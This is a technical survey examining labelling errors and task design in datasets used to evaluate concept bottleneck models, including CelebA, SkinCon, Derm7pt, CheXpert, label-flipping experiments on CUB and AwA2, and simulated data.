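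*A Quantitative Analysis of Labeling Issues in the CelebA Dataset* (2022) estimates that at least a third of the images have one or more wrong labels, and that several attributes are too inconsistent for any model to predict reliably. With 40 labels per image, an error rate of 1% per label would put a wrong label on a third of the images if errors were independent. Combining the error rates that Wu and colleagues found with Dataset Ninja's counts gives a much higher rate of about 5% for the 12 attributes alone, or 0.65 wrong labels per image.

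### A network that learns the mistakes

Wu and colleagues corrected the labels for "mouth slightly open" across the dataset. They relabelled 30% of the images by hand, including the whole test set, and used classifiers trained on those images to find errors in the rest. The share of faces labelled as having an open mouth rose from 48% to 63%.

They then trained four image networks on the original labels and on the corrected ones. Networks trained on the original labels matched about 94% of the original test labels, but only 85 to 86% of the corrected ones. Networks trained on the corrected labels matched over 95% of the corrected test labels, and 85 to 86% of the originals.

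Given the error rates in the table, a model that classified every mouth correctly would match only about 88% of the original labels. The networks trained on those labels reached 94%, so they must have learned some of the mistakes. This means the mistakes follow a pattern in the images and aren't just careless slips. A CBM that reports 94% concept accuracy for "mouth slightly open" may therefore classify the mouth correctly only 85% of the time. Maps of the pixels that influenced one of the networks support this, since they centred on the mouth after training on the corrected labels but not after training on the originals.

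### Building 256 classes from eight attributes

The most common method for creating a final label comes from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues. They took the eight attributes closest to being present in half the images and wrote each face's eight values as a binary number. A face with the values 00000101 belongs to class 5, and eight attributes give 2⁸ = 256 classes. The model learns six of the attributes as concepts and gets no labels for the other two, although the class depends on all eight. To save time, they kept one image in twelve, about 16,900, and shrank each to 64 by 64 pixels.

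The recipe doesn't name its eight attributes, but *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) lists the eight most balanced as "attractive", "mouth slightly open", "smiling", "wearing lipstick", "high cheekbones", "male", "heavy makeup" and "wavy hair". Dataset Ninja's counts give the same order, from most to least balanced. If the recipe follows that order, it hides "heavy makeup" and "wavy hair". With corrected labels, "mouth slightly open" would be less balanced than "heavy makeup", so the recipe would hide "mouth slightly open" and show "heavy makeup".

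Later papers that reuse this procedure include *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) and *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025).

*V-CEM* (2025) uses seven attributes as concepts, including "no beard", "young" and "attractive", and predicts three attributes that are not among them: "wavy hair", "black hair" and "male". The seven concepts are the most common attributes, although the paper calls them the most balanced. "No beard" is present in 83% of images, so always answering "present" gives 83% concept accuracy for it. *An Explainable Multi-Task Similarity Measure* (2026) instead uses 20 attributes as concepts and the other 20 as separate tasks, and *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) predicts whether a person is smiling from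 seven concepts.

### How a hidden attribute limits accuracy

An example with invented counts shows the effect of hiding an attribute. Suppose 100 faces are labeled with three attributes, "smiling", "lipstick" and "heavy makeup", whose combinations form eight classes. The model learns "smiling" and "lipstick" as concepts, and "heavy makeup" is hidden.

| Visible concepts | Faces with heavy makeup | Faces without | Right with the best guess |
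|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling and lipstick | 24 | 6 | 24 |
| Lipstick only | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Smiling only | 1 | 19 | 19 |
| Neither | 2 | 28 | 28 |

A strict bottleneck that gets both visible concepts right still has to guess the makeup. Its best strategy is to choose the more common value in each row, which gets 86 faces right. In general, the best possible accuracy is

Σᵥ maxₕ P(v, h)

where v runs over the combinations of visible concepts and h over the values of the hidden ones.

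If a side channel, such as a CEM's vectors, detects heavy makeup from the pixels 90% of the time, the model gets 90 of 100 faces right when both visible concepts are correct, 4 more than the strict model. If the hidden attribute were instead present in half the faces and unrelated to lipstick or smiling, the strict model would get 50 right and the side channel would add 40. The side channel's advantage therefore depends on which attribute the researcher hides.

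In the 256-class task, each combination of the six visible concepts fits four classes. A CBM that passes on only a yes or no for each concept can predict at most 2⁶ = 64 classes, so there are at least 192 it never predicts. The table shows the published task accuracies from two studies that use the recipe.

| Model | Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* |
|---|---|---|
| CBM | 24.2% (yes-or-no), 25.1% (graded scores) | 24.2% |
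| Ordinary network | 26.8% | 25.4% |
| CBM with extra unlabelled units | 30.2% | 35.4% |
| CEM | 30.6% | 34.9% |

The models with a side channel perform better, which the task's design guarantees if they learn to use the channel. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues openly chose the task to test models whose concepts are incomplete. The result is good evidence that the side channel works, but not that classifying faces requires one.

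The hidden attributes account for only part of the CBMs' low accuracy. Heavy makeup is present in 39% of CelebA's images and wavy hair in 32%, so at least 29% have neither. A CBM with perfect visible concepts could reach at least 29% accuracy by always guessing "neither", and more by using lipstick as a clue to makeup. The published CBMs scored about 24%, so they must also have made many mistakes on the visible concepts.

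The design also doesn't guarantee that CEMs beat the ordinary network, which can use any information in the image. CEMs probably do better because they are also trained on concept labels for six of the eight attributes that determine the class. The ordinary network is trained only on 256 class numbers, treated as unrelated, with about 46 training images each.

### Corrections that contain the answer

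Each concept the oracle corrects gives one binary digit of the class number and so halves the number of possible classes. Correcting all six leaves four. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that sequential and independent CBMs improved only mildly after corrections, while CEMs improved far more. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* compares its models with an estimate of the best accuracy possible from the corrected concepts alone, the quantity in the formula above. With all six concepts corrected, its model MixCEM exceeded this limit even on images with added specks, so it must have used information about the hidden attributes from the image.

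Label errors don't make the oracle's corrections look less effective in these experiments, because the same wrong label appears in both the concept and the class. Suppose CelebA marks an open mouth as closed. The oracle sets the concept to closed, which moves the prediction towards the recorded class. A person looking at the photograph would set it to open, which would move the prediction towards a different class. About 12% of faces have a wrong label for this attribute.

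A real person would have more trouble with the other attributes in the recipe. The next table shows how often Wu and colleagues' two annotators disagreed on them, how often CelebA's labels differ between copies of the same photograph, and how often the network that Liu and colleagues trained matched the labels.

| Attribute | Annotators disagree | Copies differ | Network matches CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
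| Attractive | 37.7% | 9.5% | 81% |
| Mouth slightly open | 1.7% | 3.5% | 92% |
| Smiling | 14.1% | 3.9% | 92% |
| Wearing lipstick | 13.3% | 3.1% | 93% |
| High cheekbones | 51.2% | 6.8% | 87% |
| Male | 2.3% | 0.2% | 98% |
| Heavy makeup | 18.1% | 4.9% | 90% |
| Wavy hair | 29.9% | 8.7% | 80% |

If disagreements on different attributes were independent, two people would agree on all six visible concepts for about 22% of faces, and on the class for about 12%. The networks in the published experiments match CelebA's class labels at two to three times that 12% rate.

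Two outside annotators agree no better than chance on which CelebA faces have "high cheekbones", yet the company's labels are fairly consistent between copies of the same photo, and a network can predict 87% of them. The company's staff probably followed some rule, perhaps marking cheeks lifted by a smile. A network can learn that rule, but a user who sees only the name "high cheekbones" doesn't know it and so can't reliably correct the model's prediction of the concept.

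### Attributes that predict each other

Some attributes are easy to infer from others. If no man in CelebA has the label "wearing lipstick", marking every woman as wearing lipstick and every man as not wearing it would match about 89% of the labels. The 93% in the table is only 4 points better, so high accuracy on "wearing lipstick" is weak evidence that a model looks at the lips. This resembles the species lookup on CUB, except that the attribute is inferred from sex instead of species.

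Such shortcuts also make a CBM harder to correct. If an ordinary CBM mistakes a man for a woman and predicts lipstick as a result, correcting "male" doesn't change the lipstick score. The user has to notice and correct both errors, even though the first caused the second.

### Predicting who is attractive

The other common task uses "attractive" as the final label and the remaining attributes as concepts. It is the default in PyTorch Concepts (*Source code for torch_concepts.data.datasets.celeba*). *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) predicts "attractive" and "young", using the concepts that correlate most with each.

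The "attractive" label depends on the labellers' taste. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* (2026) sorted the other 39 attributes into seven clusters and compared faces perceived as male with faces perceived as female. Faces perceived as female had the "attractive" label more often in every cluster except the one that combines facial hair, ageing and body size. A CBM trained to predict this label learns these preferences, and changing its "male" concept can change its prediction for the same face.

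The concepts also give fairly little information about the label. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks all 40 attributes by their relevance (how much information each gives about the final label) minus their redundancy (how much each overlaps with the attributes ranked above it). "Heavy makeup" and "wearing lipstick" have a relevance of about 0.12 each, a sixth of the uncertainty about whether a face is labelled attractive. "Attractive" itself ranks first, with a relevance of 0.6928. This equals the total uncertainty of the "attractive" label to four decimal places, so the final label is almost certainly in the list of concepts. A CBM with that list could predict the label from "attractive" alone, and an oracle that corrected that concept would be giving the model the label.

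Skirzyński and colleagues object that correcting a concept in this task has no clear practical purpose, so the experiments give little guidance on how to improve a model. The task technically meets one of Koh and colleagues' conditions for useful corrections, that the concepts be easier to judge than the final label. Annotators agreed on lipstick for 87% of faces and on attractiveness for 62%. But attractiveness is hard to judge because it is a matter of opinion, not because it takes expertise, as identifying a bird's species does. Someone who can see the lipstick can therefore judge the attractiveness of the face directly.

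The objection matters less for experiments that only test whether correcting a concept changes the prediction, which can be done with any label. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) tries to give the corrections a purpose by adding two invented labels, "Qualified" and "Should be Hired", for a fairness test. The labels and some of the links between them are artificial, but a user could have a reason to stop makeup from influencing a hiring decision.

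### The case for using CelebA

CelebA's main advantage over CUB and AwA2 is that its labels are per image. Two photographs of one person can differ in "smiling" or "wearing lipstick", so a model cannot predict every concept just by recognising the person. The six visible concepts are also close to balanced. Always predicting the more common label would match about 53% of their labels, compared with about 80% on CUB's 112 concepts, so high concept accuracy is harder to reach that way.

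CelebA also has 17 times as many images as CUB, enough for large experiments, but the 256-class recipe loses this advantage by keeping only one image in twelve. Using more of them would show whether the low accuracies come from the hidden attributes or from a lack of training data.

Researchers can also choose exactly which concepts to hide, compute the best accuracy that the visible labels allow, and see how close a model gets. CUB offers less control, because the remaining concepts may still be enough to identify most species. Generated datasets allow the same experiment without labelling errors, but CelebA allows it on real photographs. "Male", "eyeglasses" and "wearing hat" would be better choices than "attractive" and "high cheekbones", because people agree on them and CelebA's labels for them are mostly right. These three are less balanced, which is probably why the recipe leaves out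 two of them.

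## Skin and chest datasets labelled by clinicians or by software

SkinCon, Derm7pt and CheXpert are medical datasets, and a doctor has more reason to correct a model's predicted concepts than a viewer of celebrity photographs does. Each image or patient has its own concept labels. Dermatologists labelled SkinCon and Derm7pt, while software extracted CheXpert's labels from radiologists' reports.

### SkinCon: one dermatologist's description of each lesion

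In *SkinCon*, Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) labelled 3,230 photographs of skin disease with 48 concepts. Two dermatologists chose the concepts from standard dermatological vocabulary, and one dermatologist with six years' experience labelled every photograph. The photographs come from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection that other researchers scraped from two online atlases, and its diagnoses were not confirmed by biopsy. The team also labelled 656 photographs from Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI), where biopsies confirmed every diagnosis.

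The labeller ticked the concepts that were present, so an empty box can mean that a concept was absent, doubtful or overlooked. Some concepts also depend on size, which Daneshjou and colleagues concede is subjective to judge from a photograph. For example, a flat spot is a "macule" if less than 1 cm across and a "patch" if larger.

In one check, a dermatologist reviewed 323 photographs with their existing labels and agreed with 1,056 of 1,082 ticks (97.6%). This figure doesn't account for concepts the labeller missed, and people tend to accept an answer they have already seen. In a second check, two dermatologists labelled 956 photographs without seeing the existing labels, and agreement was 94% overall and 92% on the Fitzpatrick photographs.

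Daneshjou and colleagues don't say whether the 92% agreement covers all 48 boxes or only the ticked ones. If it covers all of them, a blank form would match about 93% of the labels, because an average photograph has about three ticks. Two dermatologists who each tick three boxes and disagree on 8% of all 48 would share only one or two ticks. If the 92% covers only ticked boxes, the labels are very consistent.

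Most of the concepts are rare. "Erythema" (redness) appears in 2,139 photographs and "plaque" (a raised, fairly broad lesion) in 1,967, but "blue" and "burrow" appear in five each. Daneshjou and colleagues found that classifiers for single concepts stopped improving at around 50 example photographs, so they used only the 22 concepts with at least that many. The other 26 account for about 6% of all ticks.

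### Why corrections fail on SkinCon

Shin and colleagues trained CBMs to separate benign from malignant lesions using these 22 concepts. Since 87% of the images belong to one class, they averaged the error rates of the two classes, so a model that always gave the same answer would have an error of 50%. Correcting every concept had reduced the error to zero on CUB, but on SkinCon it left an error of about 29%. Under sequential and joint training, corrections raised the error regardless of how they chose the concepts to correct. For joint training, they tried four weights for the concept loss, and none solved the problem.

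The test set has only about 485 images, about 63 of them malignant. Each additional malignant lesion the model misses adds 0.8 points to the average error, so the 29% is approximate.

Leakage can't explain the remaining 29%, because the oracle has replaced every concept score. That figure measures how well a single layer of weights can predict malignancy from one dermatologist's 22 yes-or-no answers.

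The label predictor must give the same answer for any two lesions with the same concept labels. The lowest average error it can reach is

½ Σᵥ min(P(v | benign), P(v | malignant))

where v runs over all combinations of concept labels. Suppose 20% of the benign lesions and 10% of the malignant ones have the labels "plaque" and "erythema" and no others. Calling them all benign misses 10% of the malignant lesions, and calling them all malignant misclassifies 20% of the benign ones. This combination alone therefore adds at least 5 points to the average error. If the label predictor in the experiment was the best possible, an error of 29% means that the benign and malignant lesions overlap by 58% in their concept labels. If a better one exists, they overlap less.

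A longer list of concepts could distinguish more lesions. In Shin and colleagues' simulated data, correcting all of the model's concepts left no error when it had the full set and about 13% error when half were hidden. Restoring SkinCon's 26 rare concepts would probably help only a little, because so few images are marked with them. The list also has no concept for an asymmetrical shape, which dermatologists look for when they suspect melanoma, or for the patient's age or changes in the lesion.

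Even a long list of concepts may not determine the diagnosis, because benign and malignant lesions can share features. Daneshjou and colleagues built a CBM from the 22 concepts, and it learned to treat "scar" as a sign that a lesion is benign. They point out that skin cancer can return beside a surgical scar and that some cancers look like scars. Labelling errors by the dermatologist would add to the overlap.

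Corrections probably made the sequential and joint models worse because of leakage. Their label predictors learned from predicted scores, and a correction removes any extra information about malignancy that those scores carried. Shin and colleagues hypothesize that both leakage and the short concept list contributed.

Their choice of starting network makes the explanation more plausible. The concept predictor began as DeepDerm, a network other researchers had trained to separate benign from malignant lesions, so its features already described malignancy before it learned any concepts. Daneshjou and colleagues warn that DeepDerm's training photographs overlap with Fitzpatrick 17k, so they tested their own models only on DDI. Shin and colleagues tested on photographs from Fitzpatrick 17k. DeepDerm may already have been trained on some of these photographs and their diagnoses, which would make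 the error before correction look too low and the harm from correction too large. Repeating the experiment with a network that had never been trained on skin diagnoses would measure this effect.

Correcting concepts tended to raise the error on SkinCon, as it did on CUB without majority voting. Both datasets have concept labels for individual images, and those labels don't determine the final label. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy for leaky models, which adds a penalty for wrong predictions when every concept has its true value, could reduce this increase in error on SkinCon. It couldn't lower the error that remains when the label predictor has only the concept labels.

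### Derm7pt: is the checklist also the diagnosis?

Derm7pt comes from the *Atlas of Dermoscopy*, which was made to teach doctors to recognise skin lesions. Dermoscopy is photography through a magnifying instrument that shows structures beneath the skin's surface. Kawahara and his colleagues released the dataset for machine learning, and he describes it in *Diagnosing Skin Lesions from Images with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019). It has 1,011 cases, each with a dermoscopy image and all but four with an ordinary photograph. A dermatologist labelled each case with a diagnosis and the seven criteria of a checklist for melanoma. Kawahara cites a source that describes agreement between observers as excellent, but users can't measure that agreement because the dataset has only one label per criterion.

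Doctors add up points for the criteria they find and suspect melanoma if the total reaches a threshold, originally 3 and later 1. The table gives each criterion's points and the number of cases that earn them. It also compares the accuracy of Kawahara's network on 395 test cases with the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

| Criterion | What earns points | Points | Cases | Most common label | Network |
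|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | atypical | 2 | 230 | 39.5% | 70.9% |
| Blue-whitish veil | present | 2 | 195 | 81.0% | 87.1% |
| Blood vessels | dotted or irregular | 2 | 71 | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Pigmentation | irregular | 1 | 305 | 56.5% | 66.1% |
| Streaks | irregular | 1 | 251 | 65.1% | 74.2% |
| Dots and globules | irregular | 1 | 448 | 44.8% | 60.0% |
| Signs of regression | present | 1 | 253 | 73.2% | 77.2% |

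Kawahara merged rare labels instead of dropping them, for example by grouping wreath-shaped vessels, which were found in two cases, with the other vessel patterns that score no points. Merging keeps every case and every criterion, but the rare patterns remain hard to learn. The network found only 13% of the dotted or irregular vessels, although they score two points. Its accuracy on vessels was still 79.7%, because most lesions have no visible vessels.

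In Derm7pt, the diagnosis is a separate label from the checklist score. It divides most melanomas by thickness in millimetres, such as "less than 0.76 mm", which pathologists measure on surgically removed tissue. If the score defined the diagnosis, a CBM with corrected criteria would only have to add up the points, and the experiment would be circular, as it nearly is for the knee X-rays.

The checklist also misclassifies many lesions. *Bulk Production Augmentation Towards Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis* (2021) cites a test in which 40 experts using it detected 75.0% of melanomas and correctly cleared 76.2% of the other lesions. The average error of about 24% is close to the 29% on SkinCon, though the lesions and the people differed. Some of the errors come from experts misjudging the criteria, so the checklist would do better by an unknown amount if the criteria were judged perfectly.

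Kawahara's network predicted melanoma better directly from the images than by scoring its own predicted checklist criteria. The probability that it ranked a melanoma above another lesion was 86.3% with direct prediction and 81.6% with the checklist score. This agrees with the other evidence that the score doesn't contain everything relevant to the diagnosis, although errors in the predicted criteria also lowered the checklist result.

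The criteria are not independent of the diagnosis, however. According to *Analysis of skin lesion images with deep learning* (2021), researchers chose the seven because they often occurred with melanoma in a set of 342 lesions. A teaching atlas may also favour textbook cases, in which the criteria are unusually clear. And if the dermatologist who labelled the criteria already knew the diagnosis, they would be more likely to call a doubtful streak irregular in a melanoma. Any of these factors would make corrections look more useful on Derm7pt than they would be in a clinic.

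*Coherent Concept-based Explanations in Medical Image* (2023) used only the dataset's 827 cases of melanoma or nevus (a mole). That subset suits the checklist, which researchers developed on those two kinds of lesion, but it excludes other growths that a doctor would also have to rule out.

### CheXpert: labels extracted from reports

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients at Stanford Hospital. The researchers wrote software to label 14 observations from the section of each radiology report that summarises the main findings. The software searches the text for phrases that radiologists had listed, then uses grammatical rules to classify each mention. "No focal consolidation" makes consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid) negative, and "cannot exclude pneumothorax" makes pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) uncertain. If the summary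 doesn't mention an observation, its label stays blank.

Irvin and colleagues' published counts have no column for blank labels. For each observation, the positive, uncertain and negative counts add up to 187,641 examinations, so the "negative" column must include the blanks. A concept label of "absent" can therefore mean that a radiologist ruled the finding out or did not mention it.

The software's labels agreed well with those of two radiologists, who labelled 1,000 reports by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. Its average F1 score was 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for recognising negative ones and 0.77 for uncertain ones. *Hesitation is defeat?* (2025) adds that such software recognises only explicit signs of doubt, such as "possibly", and often misses implied doubt.

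A label that matches the radiology report may not match the X-ray. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared the software's labels with the majority vote of five radiologists who read 500 X-ray examinations without the reports. They included only the eight observations present in at least 50 examinations, so the comparison leaves out rare ones such as fractures. The table also gives the F1 score a labeller would get by always answering "present".

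| Observation | Present on test images | Positive in training labels | Software's F1 | F1 of always "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart or central chest | 51% | 5% | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| Enlarged heart | 30% | 12% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Lung opacity | 53% | 49% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Partly collapsed lung (atelectasis) | 31% | 16% | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Fluid in the lungs (edema) | 16% | 26% | 0.53 | 0.27 |
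| Fluid around the lungs (effusion) | 21% | 40% | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Tubes and other devices | 52% | 56% | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| No finding | 12% | 9% | 0.39 | 0.22 |

The test set has one examination per patient and the training set often has several, so the two percentages are only roughly comparable. Jain and colleagues found several other reasons for the large gap for an enlarged heart or central chest. Radiologists often don't mention an enlarged heart in an intensive-care patient unless it has changed. They may describe it in the body of the report but leave it out of the summary. The opposite error occurs when a report says fluid has "decreased" since an earlier X-ray, but a radiologist who sees only the current image finds none.

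Better software wouldn't remove these errors. When a radiologist labelled the same summaries by hand, the average F1 against the images was between 0.47 and 0.56, depending on how Jain and colleagues counted uncertain answers, compared with 0.54 for the software. In an earlier check of 1,000 X-rays, *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) found no abnormality on 194 images whose reports were labelled abnormal.

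### What to do with "uncertain"

Uncertain labels are common for some concepts, such as consolidation, which is uncertain in 12.8% of examinations and positive in only 6.8%. Irvin and colleagues compared five ways of training with these labels: leaving them out, counting them as absent, counting them as present, replacing them with another network's predictions, and treating "uncertain" as a third class. Counting them as present worked best for atelectasis, with a ranking score of 0.858 (where 0.5 is chance) against 0.811 for counting them as absent. It gave the lowest score for consolidation, though the difference could be due to chance.

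Radiology reports often contain the phrase "atelectasis versus consolidation". The software marks both as uncertain, but the radiologists who looked at the images often decided that atelectasis was present and consolidation was not. In those cases, a single rule for all uncertain labels gets one of the two concepts wrong.

### What a concept model learns from report labels

A concept predictor trained on these labels learns to predict whether a radiologist would mention a finding in the summary. Random omissions matter less than systematic ones because training averages over many reports. Irvin and colleagues' network agreed with the image-reading radiologists at least as well as the report labels did on most of the five findings they tested. But if radiologists rarely mention enlarged hearts in intensive care, for example, the network can learn to lower its score for "enlarged heart" when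 an image shows the tubes that intensive care patients have.

A doctor who corrects that score to "present" gives the label predictor a different kind of information from what it was trained on, because its weights were fitted to enlarged hearts that someone thought worth reporting. On CUB, a similar mismatch with the voted label occurs when a person sees white underparts on a black tern.

CheXpert also has no diagnosis separate from its 14 observations. The software marks "no finding" as positive when it labels no disease as positive or uncertain, so a CBM that predicted "no finding" from the other labels would be relearning the software's rule, as in the face task built from eight attributes.

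*Beyond Explanation* (2026) had experts evaluate its medical concept model's predictions and interventions on ultrasound images from the Mayo Clinic, but checked the model's chest X-ray predictions against written reports. If the model correctly detects an enlarged heart that the report doesn't mention, that check counts the prediction as an error. The paper also shows cases where changing the weight of a misleading concept corrected a prediction. These interventions left the concept's value unchanged, so they don't test whether a doctor's corrections to concept values would help.

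## Datasets with known labels: added errors and generated images

Researchers can estimate how often CheXpert's or CUB's labels are wrong, but they can't remove the errors and retrain the same model. Two kinds of experiment come close. In the first, researchers treat a dataset's labels as correct and add a known number of errors. In the second, they choose the concept values and generate the inputs from them, so every label is correct unless they deliberately add errors.

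### Flipping labels at random

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, added errors to CUB and AwA2. They changed each yes-or-no concept label to its opposite with a fixed probability, independently of all the others, and changed final labels to a random other class at the same rate. Their main experiments use independent training. The table adds their results for joint training on CUB. (The dash marks a value that they show only in a chart.)

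| Labels flipped | CUB concepts, independent | CUB species, independent | CUB concepts, joint | CUB species, joint | AwA2 animals, independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5% | 74.3% | 92.4% | – | 86.5% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 85.9% | 75.2% | 85.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 78.4% | 69.2% | 82.3% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 67.6% | 59.8% | 77.1% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 57.3% | 50.1% | 41.9% |

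Flipping 10% of the concept and species labels lowered the independent CBM's species accuracy on CUB by 16.6 points. Flipping 30% lowered accuracy by 51 points on CUB but only 9.4 on AwA2, which has a quarter as many classes and far more attributes than are needed to distinguish them. Flipping only the concept labels did almost as much damage as flipping both kinds, while flipping only the species labels did little. Park and colleagues think wrong species labels do little damage because a single layer of weights has too little capacity to memorise them.

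The loss of accuracy from flipped labels also depends on how the label predictor learns. With 30% of labels flipped, a sequential CBM named 47.0% of the birds correctly and an independent CBM 23.3%, although both use the same concept predictor. The independent model's label predictor learned from the flipped labels themselves, while the sequential model's learned from predicted scores, which average over many flips.

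With 40% of the labels flipped, joint training kept species accuracy at 50.1%, so it would look like the most robust of the three on task accuracy alone. But the joint model matched only 57.3% of the concept labels, while always answering "absent" would match about 80%. It still recognised species, but through scores that no longer described the concepts they were named after.

### What the "clean" labels were

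The CUB labels that Park and colleagues treat as clean are almost certainly the majority-voted ones. They say that they use Koh and colleagues' 112 attributes and don't mention voting. But when they corrected every concept of the CBM trained without flips, its species accuracy was 99.8%. Saralajew and colleagues reached only 37.5% with the workers' own per-image answers, so the corrections must have come from labels that identify the species. The condition with no flips therefore already contains the errors that voting introduced, such as a male's crown colour on every female, and the experiment measures the harm from further errors.

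Random flips are also unusually easy to undo in class-level labels. CUB has about 30 training photographs per species, which all have the same labels before the flips. With 20% of the labels flipped, a second majority vote within each species would restore practically every entry in the species table, and with 40% flipped it would still get about 86% of them right. A second vote would not correct the errors left by CUB's original vote, because they are identical in every photograph of a species.

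In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Park and colleagues had ChatGPT decide which of CUB's concepts each species has. Its answers agreed with only 21.8% of the dataset's labels. (The measure probably ignores concepts that both mark as absent, since a blank table would agree on about 80% of entries.) A CBM trained on ChatGPT's labels still reached 68.5% species accuracy, a loss of 5.8 points, which is about a third of the loss from flipping 10% of the labels. A wrong table can still give each species its own row, which a model can learn to recognise, whereas random flips give each photograph of a species a different row. Task accuracy therefore falls sharply when labels are inconsistent and much less when they are consistently wrong, as voted labels can be.

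Park and colleagues also tried more structured errors, such as flipping labels only within one group of concepts like wing colour, and accuracy fell in much the same way. These errors still varied between photographs, so they don't reproduce the case where a species has the same wrong label in every photograph.

### The concepts that lose the most

The flips were spread evenly across concepts, but accuracy fell more for some concepts than for others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy fell by more than the average over all 112. For Le Conte's sparrow, about 23% of the concepts were susceptible. With 40% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 39.6% on the susceptible concepts and 98.6% on the rest. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in the label predictor were all susceptible.

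They suggest that susceptible concepts have more ambiguous meanings, but random flips don't depend on meaning. A simpler explanation is that the susceptible concepts are mostly the ones the species has. About 21% of CUB's labels are "present", close to the 23%. A predictor that has learned little from corrupted labels will tend to answer "absent", which is wrong only for the concepts the species has. Those concepts are also likely to get large weights, which would explain the overlap. Separate figures for present and absent labels would settle the question, but the paper doesn't give them.

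Its examples of individual concepts are doubtful for another reason. They include "blue upperparts", "orange wings" and "spatulate bill", but in the PyTorch Concepts list of the 112 concepts, blue appears only for the forehead and crown, and orange doesn't appear. The paper may have matched some names to the wrong columns, which wouldn't affect its accuracy figures.

### Two remedies and a different loss

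Park and colleagues' first remedy is sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training method. At each step, SAM finds the small change to the network's weights that would raise the error most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This steers training towards weights that can change slightly without raising the error much, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual wrong labels. With 20% of CUB's labels flipped, SAM raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. With no labels flipped, the gain was larger, from 74.3% to 79.0%, so much of SAM's benefit is unrelated to label errors.

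The second remedy is to correct the most uncertain concepts first, a rule that Shin and colleagues had tested on CUB. With 20% of labels flipped, using the class-level labels to correct ten random concepts raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 62.1%, while correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 82.0%. Adding SAM brought it to 85.1%. With 40% flipped, the two remedies together reached only 12.4% after ten corrections. Correcting all 112 concepts gave 53.1%, because corrections change only the label predictor's inputs, not the weights it learned from flipped labels.

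*Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* changes the concept loss. The usual loss moves a concept's score towards its label on every image. The new loss samples a yes or no, using the model's score as the probability of yes, and moves the score only if the sample differs from the label. On average, this multiplies the usual step by the probability the model gives to the opposite of the label. If the label is "present" and the score is 0.9, the average step shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01. If the score is 0.1, perhaps because the label is wrong, the step shrinks only from 0.9 to 0.81.

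The paper proves that label errors disturb the training gradient less under the new loss. The proof works because every step is smaller, including the steps from correct labels, so it doesn't show that the model learns the true labels better. The experiments are better evidence. In one, the researchers flipped CUB's labels at rates based on the workers' certainty scores, from 10% of the "definitely" answers to 40% of the "not visible" ones. A joint CBM reached 73.3% species accuracy with the usual loss and 79.3% with the new one. Like SAM, the new loss also helped without added errors, by 4.7 points.

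Certainty-based flips put the errors where CUB's workers were unsure, which is more realistic than spreading them evenly. But the wrong label is still chosen at random. A person who is unsure about a buff belly may call it white or brown but is unlikely to call it purple, while a random flip can produce any of these.

Zhang and colleagues added errors to up to half of the predicted concepts for each photograph at test time, leaving the training labels unchanged. Choosing the species whose list of concepts was closest to the predictions lost less accuracy than using a standard label predictor, especially when there were many errors. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum magnifies a mistake on a concept with a large weight, while the distance to a list counts every concept.

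### Simulated classes

Shin and colleagues generated data to study what happens when concepts are missing or truly vary within a class, which can't be studied by flipping labels. They did this because they couldn't explain from real datasets why corrections worked so much better on CUB than on SkinCon. Each example has 100 yes-or-no concepts, about 80% of them absent, as on CUB. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, computed from the concepts with a random matrix, plus noise. The 100 classes are paired, and the two classes in each pair differ on only two concepts.

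Halving the error took two corrections at a moderate level of input noise and 17 at an extreme level. Correcting every concept still reduced the error to zero, as long as the concept list was complete.

Hiding half of the concepts left an error of about 13% after full correction, almost exactly what the design of the data implies. The chance that the two concepts separating a pair of classes are both hidden is 50/100 × 49/99, or about 25%. The model then has to guess between the two classes and is wrong half the time, which gives an error of 12.4%. If the classes differed on 16 concepts, as the species that CBMs confuse on CUB may, hiding half of all concepts would almost never hide all 16. The experiment shows that missing concepts set a minimum error, but the size of that minimum depends on how similar the classes are.

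In a third version, Shin and colleagues reversed each concept value of each example with probability d before computing its input. The labels stay correct, so this imitates real variation, like the white underparts of some black terns, and not careless annotators. The error rose both before and after correction. For a pair of classes that differ on two concepts, the best possible classifier confuses them when both values are reversed, and half the time when one is:

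d² + ½ × 2d(1 − d) = d

If 10% of the values vary, at least 10% of the examples remain misclassified even when a perfect expert supplies every concept. Only adding concepts that distinguish the classes can reduce this error, so more careful labelling won't help.

### Robots with a known rule

Simulated lists of numbers contain nothing for a person to look at. Skirzyński and colleagues generate pictures of robots, which a model must sort into two fictional types called Glorps and Drents. The robots differ in nine body parts, and the generator can draw 7,680 of them in 71 colour schemes. Each part counts as 1 if the robot has the named form and 0 if not, and the type depends on the sum

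score = 6 × (closed mouth + round body + round head + antennae + triangular ears) + 8 × pointy feet − 3 × knees − 2 × elbows − 16.5

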